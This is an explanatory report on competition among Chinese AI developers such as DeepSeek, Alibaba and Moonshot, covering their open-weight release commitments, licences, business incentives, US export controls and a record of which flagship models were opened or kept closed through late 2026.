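# Competition among Chinese AI developers and their open-source commitments

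## Who are the Chinese AI developers, and what have they promised to release?

About a dozen Chinese companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that are some months behind the best in the world. Many of these companies let anyone download their models, while the leading American laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves private. Open release spread among Chinese companies after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1, a model that scored close to OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. By the summer of 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website where developers post models, according to figures in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight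 models* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The same companies compete fiercely for customers, investors and attention, and it is uncertain whether they will keep publishing their models under that pressure. In August 2026 Alibaba published a model from its top tier, Max, for the first time. In November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, but kept it closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Whether Alibaba broke a promise depends on what it had committed to, and some Chinese developers have made much firmer promises than others.

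### The competitors

Of the eleven firms that matter most here, six are conglomerates that earn most of their money outside AI models, and five are pure-play developers, whose main business is the models.

| Developer | Kind of firm | Main model family | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Conglomerate | Qwen | Online retail, cloud computing |
| Tencent | Conglomerate | Hunyuan (now HY) | Games, advertising, payments |
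| ByteDance | Conglomerate | Doubao, Seed | Advertising and sales on Douyin and TikTok |
| Baidu | Conglomerate | Ernie | Search advertising, cloud computing |
| Huawei | Conglomerate | Pangu | Network equipment, phones, chips |
| Xiaomi | Conglomerate | MiMo | Phones, household devices, cars |
| DeepSeek | Pure-play | DeepSeek V and R series | Paid access to its models, mostly by businesses |
| Moonshot AI | Pure-play | Kimi | Subscriptions, paid access |
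| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Pure-play | GLM | Installations for businesses and public bodies, paid access |
| MiniMax | Pure-play | MiniMax M series | Consumer apps, paid access |
| StepFun | Pure-play | Step | Paid access, models for phones and cars |

The conglomerates differ in how much they publish. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), a survey from February, describes Alibaba as the most committed of them, releasing Qwen models in many sizes and tying them to its own cloud and chips. Tencent began by building DeepSeek's model into its consumer products, then stepped up releases of its own models from May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D. Baidu kept its models closed for years before it published the Ernie 4.5 series. ByteDance publishes selectively, with releases that include a coding model and a test set for reasoning, and competes through products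 like the Doubao app, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive told staff that the company would keep developing its own models even if its short-term standing suffered, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026).

A pure-play developer has no other business, such as e-commerce or games, to fund its work. DeepSeek was long an exception because the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered its costs. According to meeting minutes leaked in the summer of 2026, Liang told investors that business customers brought in most of the company's revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that these customers must be paying to use models on DeepSeek's computers, because the company earns nothing when a firm runs the published models itself. The evidence is somewhat uncertain, since The Low Down's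 *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

Some of these companies also own stakes in their rivals. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Z.ai in 2023. In 2026, Tencent put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated. The field will probably shrink. Investors used to call Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI the six "AI tigers", but Baichuan and 01.AI have since stopped competing to build the largest general models. In the leaked transcript, Liang predicts that three or four Chinese developers will be left in real competition.

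### Downloading a model or paying for access

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can then run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever their licence. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 as its flagship (the most capable general model a developer offers at a given time). *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes.

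Most customers never work with the weights directly. They buy hosted access, sending text to a model on somebody else's computers, usually through a programming interface (API), and paying by the token, a fragment of a word.

Suppose a hospital uses Alibaba's Qwen4-Max to summarise 5,000 patient files a day, each about 4,000 tokens long, or 20 million tokens in total. According to Stan, Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens, so reading the files would cost $30 a day, plus a charge for the summaries. The hospital needs no special hardware, but it has to send its files to Alibaba's computers and rely on Alibaba to keep selling the model at a price it can afford.

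With Kimi K3, the hospital can instead download the weights and run the model on its own machines, so no file leaves the building and nobody else can switch the model off. But it must pay for those machines. K3's weights alone require twelve Nvidia H200s, a widely used AI chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. This makes no financial sense for $30 worth of reading a day. A hospital would do it for privacy and control, or because it had far more text to process.

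The hospital could also go to an inference provider, a company that runs models, often other developers' open-weight models, and sells access to them. The provider downloads K3 once and spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. The hospital can choose a provider in its own country or switch to another if the price rises. This can also help the developer. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were released, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot didn't have the capacity to serve.

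None of this is possible with Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba raises the price or retires the model, the hospital has to accept it or start again with a different one.

### Open weights, open source and permissive licences

Firms and journalists often call models like K3 "open source", but in the strict sense the term requires more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, completed a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. The developer must also supply what people need to do this, including the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and detailed information about where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and processed them (InfoQ, 2024).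 In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative complains of "openwashing", companies' use of the label for systems whose licences restrict what people may do.

By this standard, few, if any, of the Chinese flagships count as open source. DeepSeek licenses its weights freely, but not its training data. According to Xinhua, Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. That is more than many developers release, but the items Xinhua lists do not include a full account of the training data. So the hospital could run K3 and train it further on its own files, but it could not find out what data K3 was trained on or rebuild the model from scratch.

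When Chinese founders promise "open source", they nearly always mean downloadable weights, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking their word by withholding training data they never offered.

Weights come with a licence that sets out what users may do with them. A permissive licence allows almost everything, including commercial use and the sale of modified versions, for no fee. The MIT licence, the shortest of the common ones, lets users copy, change, distribute and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. It provides no warranty. The Apache 2.0 licence is similarly permissive but also explicitly grants patent rights, which lapse if the user sues over patents in the licensed work. It requires users to mark the files they have changed. DeepSeek has used the MIT licence for its main models since R1, and Z.ai has used it for its GLM models since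 July 2025. Alibaba chose Apache 2.0 for the open models of its Qwen3 generation. Some developers write their own terms. Moonshot, for example, added a condition for very large commercial users to the MIT text.

A model can have a permissive licence without being open source in the strict sense. DeepSeek's weights have one of the most permissive licences available, but its models still don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because the licence covers only what DeepSeek has chosen to release.

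### Four kinds of commitment

An open-weight commitment here means a stated promise to publish model weights or an established practice of publishing them. Chinese developers have made such commitments in four ways: founders have declared open release a principle, and firms have promised to publish particular models, published weights so regularly that users expect it, and attached licences to weights they had already published.

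The best-known statement of principle comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the reporter pointed out that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both moved from open to closed models and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered, explaining that a strong technical ecosystem had to come first. The statement is firm, but it specifies no model or date and gives outsiders no rights. Two years later, Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported from an account of the investor meeting that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. That is weaker than "will not", although the word may be the journalists' rather than Liang's.

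Not all of his other principles have lasted. According to the article that Sinocism translated, he had a rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", and the 2026 funding round broke it. (In the 2024 interview itself, he said only that he would not raise money in the short term.) DeepSeek has so far held to openness longer than it held to financial independence. Such principles are evidence of what a founder wants at the time, and he can change his mind without breaking any contract.

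A promise about a named model is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the files appear. The launch page for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), stated, "The full model weights will be released by July 27, 2026." The company also posted a countdown, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), with the text "Open weights, released right here on this page". The files appeared on July 27. For about ten days before that, K3 was available only as a hosted product, so Moonshot briefly had no competition from other hosts.

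In July, Alibaba made a similar promise to publish its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max. When the model launched in August, eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks* reported that the weights were due the following week, and Alibaba released them on schedule. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the model Alibaba sold could interpret images, but the downloadable version took in and produced only text. A firm can therefore keep a promise to publish "the weights" while holding back part of the product, unless it has specified which weights it means.

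Alibaba seems not to have promised to release the weights for Qwen4-Max. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the launch post, notes that Alibaba plans to open smaller Qwen4 models but does not mention weights for Max.

By keeping Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba disappointed an expectation that its earlier releases had created. Its habit of open release is strongest for smaller models. By mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on top of Qwen, against 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, by Hugging Face's count. Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model before Qwen3.8-Max in August, although Stan's contrast between the closed Qwen4-Max and "earlier Qwen flagships" suggests a longer practice. DeepSeek has been more consistent, publishing the weights of nearly all its main models since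 November 2023; the exceptions include an early preview of R1. Either company could stop publishing weights without announcing a change.

Only the licence has legal force, and only for weights that people already have. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but it could not remove the copies on other people's machines or the models others had built from them. A developer also could not easily withdraw the permission. Under Apache 2.0, the copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence does not include those words, but it has no clause that lets the developer end the permission, and a user who follows its brief conditions faces little risk. A developer that changes its mind can put stricter terms on the next version or choose not to release it.

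Customers usually care more about that next version. Alibaba replaced Qwen3.8-Max as its flagship after just over three months. The hospital that downloaded the older model may keep it indefinitely, but without image support or any improvements except those it makes itself. The newer model stays on Alibaba's computers.

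## Why would competing firms give their models away?

A company that publishes its flagship model under a permissive licence lets competitors sell access to it and keep all the money. This can still make sense if the company gains more from publicity, sales of other products or better recruits than it loses in paid use. How much it can gain depends on what kind of company it is and what its rivals have already published.

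### What a developer gets in return

Little-known companies have the most to gain from the attention a free model can attract. A buyer who can afford the best American model has little reason to pay an unknown company in Hangzhou for a slightly worse one, but may well try a free download. Chinese developers won users around the world this way in 2023 and 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published in April 2026. ChinaTalk adds that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one nobody wants to pay for.

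DeepSeek had no consumer app or outside investors when it published its V2 model in May 2024, with a paper explaining how V2 saved memory. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, thought the paper might be the best of the year, and a former OpenAI employee used V2's training setup for his own models, according to ChinaTalk's translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

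This kind of attention gets scarcer as more firms seek it. After R1, the other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, spent 2025 trying to repeat DeepSeek's success with open models of their own. In January 2026, Z.ai co-hosted a summit in Beijing where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed open and closed models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had just taken the company public in Hong Kong. He was the first to caution against the industry's enthusiasm, despite the momentum behind open models, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

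Alibaba was already famous, and for it a published model works more like a free sample. Suppose a small company downloads a Qwen model and builds a customer-service tool on it. The company then needs computers to run the tool, which Alibaba can rent to it. If the tool outgrows the small model, Alibaba can sell access to a larger one. Alibaba's cloud is a complementary asset, something that earns money alongside a model. According to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, a discussion on CCTV, China's state broadcaster, described the strategy in much the same way, with Alibaba selling models through its cloud and using open release to attract developers and companies. The strategy's weakness is that the small company can rent its computers from Tencent or Amazon instead.

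Giving models away may help Huawei sell chips and Xiaomi sell phones and cars. But a company that only develops models has little to sell except access to them, which other hosts can offer as soon as the weights are released.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares open release with outsourcing. Manufacturers traditionally kept the most valuable work and contracted out the cheap, labour-intensive stages, whereas AI developers who publish weights give away something that was expensive to make. Foster calls this "strategic market openness" and suggests that it has to do with investors' expectations and the need to build a market quickly when the winner may take all of it. Developers also keep most of their training data and methods private, so companies that adopt the weights may still depend on them for updates. Alibaba, for example, could give away one generation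 of Qwen and still have customers for the next.

Foreign customers have another reason to want the weights. A German manufacturer may not want to send its designs to computers in China, or to rely on a supplier that Washington might cut off. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, notes that Z.ai has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it. A manufacturer that runs the model itself avoids both problems. Business users on the CCTV programme also gave security and local deployment among their reasons for choosing open models. But small models may be enough to win foreign customers' trust. ChinaTalk says that these models help Chinese firms sell abroad, though not enough to pay for the largest data centres.

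There is some evidence on how far the trust extends. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers in the United States and China engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates in scientific papers. American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose Chinese models. They may be right, but patent applications normally become public only 18 months after filing, so most of those visible by mid-2026 predate R1.

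When Liang explained his reasons in 2024, he talked mostly about people. He argued that closed source protects a company only for a while, because others catch up, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He said that the company loses nothing by publishing and that researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". This makes sense for a company that hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, whom ByteDance or Alibaba could afford to pay more. According to the leaked transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, he called keeping the team together the company's one core interest. But researchers can also win recognition by publishing papers without releasing the weights.

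Publishing can also hurt a competitor, by offering its customers something free to switch to. A conglomerate has the most to gain from this. Tencent loses little if models become cheap, while a pure-play rival could lose its main income. (Tencent also owns stakes in DeepSeek and Z.ai, however, and would be damaging its own investments.)

A firm can do this damage unintentionally. DeepSeek charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for hosted access to V2. ByteDance soon matched DeepSeek's price, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs too. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said that the company's costs had fallen, that the new price still left a small profit, and that the reaction had surprised him. His account doesn't prove much, since a founder is unlikely to admit that he planned to ruin his competitors. But if the price was profitable, DeepSeek had enough reason to charge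 it without wanting to hurt them.

Liang also presents openness as a matter of principle. In the leaked transcript, he says that DeepSeek's purpose requires it, while another developer, whose name is redacted, seems to open its models because it has to. He also argues on commercial grounds that the AI market will be too big for one company to keep, and that a company that tries will lose to one that is content with less. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* summarises his view of AI as a tide that no single company can own.

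### When does publishing pay?

A simple rule can weigh these gains against the main cost, the customers who leave for other hosts. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm gains by publishing a model if

*gm* + *A* > *sP*

*g* is the extra sales of complementary products that publishing the weights brings, and *m* is the profit margin on those sales. *A* is the value of the attention, including any help with hiring or fundraising. *P* is the profit the firm would make from hosted access if it kept the weights to itself, and *s* is the share of that profit it would lose to other hosts by publishing. *g*, *A* and *P* are in millions of dollars over the same period, such as a year.

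A hypothetical conglomerate with a cloud business earns $100 million from hosted access to its model. If it published the model, other hosts would take 40 percent of that, or $40 million. Publishing would also bring in $60 million of additional cloud sales at a 25 percent margin, which makes $15 million of profit, and attention worth another $10 million. The firm would lose $40 million to gain $25 million, so it keeps the model closed.

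Suppose that a rival publishes a similar model. Customers can get nearly the same thing elsewhere, so the firm's profit from hosted access falls to $50 million whatever it does. Publishing would now cost the firm only $20 million, so it publishes its model too. But if the rival has already taken much of the attention, and being second to publish is worth only $4 million in attention, the total gain from publishing is $19 million and the firm keeps its model closed. The table also shows two variations.

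| Situation | Gain, *gm* + *A* ($ million) | Loss, *sP* ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model | 15 + 10 = 25 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Stay closed |
| A rival opens a similar model | 15 + 10 = 25 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | Open |
| The rival also takes most of the attention | 15 + 4 = 19 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | Stay closed |
| A rival opens, and the firm has nothing else to sell | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | Stay closed |
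| No rival, but other hosts take only a tenth | 15 + 10 = 25 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Open |

Given the fourth row, it seems odd that pure-play developers publish their models at all. Either they benefit far more from attention than a conglomerate does, which is plausible for a company looking for investors, or they expect to lose few customers to other companies that host those models.

Liang expects to lose few customers to other hosts. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices so that a new machine pays for itself in about ten months, and he says that outside hosts cannot make money at those prices because their costs are higher. If so, *s* is close to zero and openness costs DeepSeek very little, as in the last row. He concedes that this would not work for a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, because other hosts could undercut it. So *s* depends on price. A developer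 that charges more earns more from each customer but makes it easier for other hosts to compete. Liang had an interest in reassuring investors, but his argument is consistent with The Low Down's translation of the same meeting, in which he rules out windfall profits for model companies.

If the rule holds, firms will open their models when an open rival has matched them and close them when they are ahead, which can be tested against release dates. A firm that is ahead has the most to lose from giving its weights to other hosts, because its customers can't get the same quality elsewhere. A firm that a free model has already matched has lost much of the income from those customers anyway.

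The table's third row is an important exception to the prediction. The conglomerate opens its model only if its profit from hosted access is below $62.5 million, which is its gain of $25 million divided by 0.4. Once the rival has taken most of the attention, the threshold drops to $47.5 million. A firm with customers who won't switch and little publicity left to win may therefore respond to an open rival by staying closed.

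Timing matters for the same reason. If the conglomerate expects its rival to publish next month, most of its profit from hosted access will soon halve anyway. By publishing first, it gains $25 million and loses a little over $20 million. If it waits, it will prefer to keep its model closed. So a firm can be pushed to publish early just because it expects a rival to publish.

Firms can also release some models openly and keep others closed. Foster's table of major releases includes small versions of Google's and OpenAI's main models, and an old version of Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. A leading developer can get some attention this way without giving away the model that earns the most. A fair test of the prediction therefore has to look at flagship models, since a firm may publish dozens of small models while keeping its best one closed.

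### Formal models of release

Researchers have built more rigorous models of release decisions, but mostly to answer other questions. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks which release policy is best for society when both attackers and defenders can use a model, for instance to find software flaws. The developer can control access itself, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost no restrictions.

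The analysis depends on what attackers and defenders can use instead if a model is withheld. Skilled attackers might steal its weights, train a copy on its outputs or use a competitor's model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. In the baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Withholding the model then gives the attackers an advantage, because they have the capability for longer.

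The formula for what publication adds is short. If a model gives a group an amount of capability *q*, and the group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, immediate release raises its expected capability at time *t* by

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

With *q* set to 1 and Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, releasing a model adds about 0.39 to skilled attackers' expected capability after one year and about 0.50 to defenders'. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. But casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly the maximum of 1.

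Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many casual attackers there are, how much damage they do, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights. If selected defenders get a model early, they must put protections in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. When Commey compared the policies across thousands of combinations of assumptions, each policy came out best under some of them, and how often it did depended strongly on the range of values allowed. Commey therefore doesn't conclude whether developers should publish.

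Commey defines a private company's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. A company that bears none of the harm decides on profit alone, as in the illustration above. Suppose instead that publication would cause $80 million of additional harm and the company expects to bear a tenth of it, perhaps through lawsuits or lost business. The $20 million loss in the table's second row becomes $28 million, and the company keeps its model closed.

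A rival's open model also reduces the misuse risk that publication adds, because attackers who can already download a similar model gain less from another one. In Commey's formula, a competitor's release is one source of substitutes, so it raises λ, the rate at which substitutes appear, and lowers the added risk. A company that worries about misuse therefore has a further reason to publish once a rival has. However, this does not confirm the prediction about competition, because Commey treats λ as given and does not include a rival that responds to the company's choice.

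Other models come closer to describing competition. According to Commey, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel study developers who choose how open to be while still racing to build a model, and Landolt and colleagues treat the timing of release as a game in which one player moves before the other. Xu and colleagues treat openness as an economic choice by firms that depend on one another in a supply chain. All of these allow for more strategy than the simple rule does, but none deals specifically with a Chinese conglomerate deciding whether to publish after DeepSeek has.

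### Did American export controls make openness attractive?

Another explanation is American policy. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Jin and colleagues argue that the restrictions made open models more valuable in China, because people can run and adapt them without relying on technology that a foreign government might cut off.

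The controls could also mean that a developer loses fewer customers by publishing its models. If it is short of chips, as Moonshot was when it launched Kimi K3, it loses nothing when customers it would have turned away go to another host. Openness may also help China's own chip makers, which can test and adjust their hardware on models they can download. Liang said in 2024 that many of these chip makers struggled because they had no technical community and learned of new developments second-hand. DeepSeek now works with Huawei, which has reportedly allocated it 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk.

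Jin and colleagues studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project in order to change it, around major American policy announcements. Forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one more copy a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. The researchers also found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted, relative to research in other countries, towards ways of running and adapting models with less computing power.

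These patterns fit the argument but don't establish it, and Jin and colleagues describe them as associations. The argument is about why companies publish weights, but forks measure what programmers do with open software. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and does not allow users in China, so Chinese programmers had good reason to turn to open models even if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Jin and colleagues also note that China and the United States both had policies in favour of open-source AI before the controls on advanced chips escalated.

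Chinese developers are short of computing power, according to Luong. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investments, compared with less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers, although another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. By Luong's figures, xAI used more than thirty times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Luong sees the shortage as one reason Chinese developers experiment with more efficient methods, but calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

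Companies without such a shortage have also published their best models. Foster's table includes Meta, which had enormous computing resources, and Mistral in France. Both trailed OpenAI at the time. Being behind therefore seems enough to make openness attractive, even without export controls. The controls may still matter indirectly, by keeping Chinese developers behind.

The controls also affect Chinese companies less evenly than the argument suggests. Visitors to Chinese laboratories in 2026 learned that developers still train their leading models largely on recent Nvidia-class chips, which they access through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Nor can the controls easily explain why DeepSeek publishes its main models while ByteDance, under the same American rules, keeps many of its models closed.

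A shortage of chips can also push a company to keep its models closed. Chinese developers have much less money to spend on computing power than their American competitors. ChinaTalk estimates that investors from the Gulf states have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that has to pay for chips out of its own sales has a strong reason to keep its best model for paying customers. The export controls were still in force in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai launched GLM-5-Turbo, both without releasing the weights.

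## What did developers do when their rivals opened or closed models?

Chinese developers often publish a model soon after a rival has done so, but only about half of the main release decisions fit the prediction that firms open their models when rivals have matched them and close them when they are ahead. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 when it was the strongest Chinese model. Alibaba launched five main versions of its Max model between January 2025 and November 2026. Before each launch, a rival had published or promised to publish a strong open model, yet Alibaba released the weights of only one version, Qwen3.8-Max.

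### Alibaba usually kept its best model closed

Stan's contrast with "earlier Qwen flagships" does not hold for the Max tier. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that the open model in August was the exception in that tier.

Alibaba was already keeping its most advanced models proprietary in September 2024, when it released more than 100 open ones. Its first flagship after DeepSeek's R1, the most influential open release in China, was also closed. Alibaba launched that model, Qwen2.5-Max, in January 2025, nine days after R1 was published, and said it outperformed V3, DeepSeek's main general model. Alibaba sold access to Qwen2.5-Max but did not release its weights.

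| Launch | Alibaba's leading general model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, sold as Qwen3.5-Plus | Open, but the hosted version had extra features |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed; smaller Qwen3.6 models open |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, without image input or the non-thinking mode |
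| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed; a smaller Qwen4 model open from December |

Stan's wording has some basis. In April 2025 Alibaba presented its largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, as its flagship and let anyone download it. Five months later it released Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion parameters, without publishing the weights. In February 2026 Alibaba published its largest Qwen3.5 model, but two months later it did not publish the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen4-Max was the third case in which a closed model replaced an open one at the top of the range, so customers who had followed Qwen since 2025 had good reason to expect it.

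### From Kimi K3 to Qwen4-Max

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presented the model under the title "Open Frontier Intelligence". On 19 July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights. Moonshot did not release K3's weights until 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

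If Alibaba was reacting to K3, it was reacting to Moonshot's stated plans. A company may gain by moving early in this situation. Alibaba promptly promised to release its own weights, which got it into the same news stories.

Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and published the weights on 12 or 13 August (accounts differ, perhaps because of time zones). The downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token. It lacks the hosted version's image input and non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

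The hospital that summarises 5,000 patient files a day could not give the model a scanned letter or an X-ray. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each summary, the hospital would also have to generate 5 million extra tokens a day on its own machines. Customers of Alibaba's cloud could send such images and turn the reasoning off.

Two days after the large model, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which is about one-ninetieth the size and has the two features missing from the large model, image input and a non-thinking mode. So Alibaba was willing to give these features away, but not in its most capable model. Other developers did not hold back image input. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the published K3.1 Pro as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text, and DeepSeek lists its downloadable V4.1-Flash as taking both images and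 text.

On 26 August Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a medium-sized model built on the design it was preparing for Qwen4, according to Constantin (2026) in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*. Rivals could study the design nearly three months before Alibaba launched a flagship that used it. Alibaba later withheld the expensive part, a very large model trained on that design.

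Alibaba opened a limited preview of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on November 11, began general sales on November 16, and said it planned to release smaller Qwen4 models as open source, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, so Alibaba's reason for withholding it was not that it was too big for outsiders to run.

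Alibaba began to keep the promise about smaller models on 4 December, when it published Qwen4-35B-A3B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It accepts images and video, and users can switch its reasoning off. The Taiwanese daily 自由時報 called it the first open-weight Qwen4 model in *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) and reported that a compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On Hugging Face's blog, merve and Yakefu's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026) presented it as a model for people's own devices.

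A model of this size is useful to the hospital, which could run it on one good desktop computer instead of twelve data-centre chips. But it is only about one-seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max.

### When did Baidu and Moonshot turn to openness?

Baidu's change of course is the clearest response to R1. In 2024 its founder, Robin Li, argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. On 14 February 2025, 25 days after R1 appeared, Baidu announced that it would open the Ernie 4.5 series from 30 June. It launched the first Ernie 4.5 model as a hosted product in March and published ten versions of the series on the promised date.

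Baidu returned to a closed model with Ernie 5.0, which it unveiled in November 2025. ChinaTalk wrote in April 2026 that Baidu now opens older generations and builds the newest one into its own products.

Moonshot took longer to switch to open models and has kept releasing them for longer. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published a technical paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 but not the weights. DeepSeek got nearly all the attention. Moonshot released the weights of a small research model in February and, on 11 July, those of Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter flagship. It has released the weights of each main model since.

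Baidu and Moonshot turned to open models after DeepSeek's R1, but other companies had started earlier. Alibaba had been releasing weights since 2023, Tencent published a large Hunyuan model in November 2024, and MiniMax published its MiniMax-01 models in mid-January 2025, a few days before R1. R1's release probably led Baidu and Moonshot to join a practice that was already spreading.

### The record for the other developers

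The table lists notable release decisions outside Alibaba up to 5 December 2026.

| Developer | Model | Launch | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, official version | 13 August 2026 | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Hosted first, open from 27 July |
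| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Hosted first, open by 5 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Hosted, weights planned |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Open |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December 2026 | Hosted, weights planned |
| StepFun | Step3 | July 2025 | Open |
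| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | Hosted first, open from 30 June |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | Closed |
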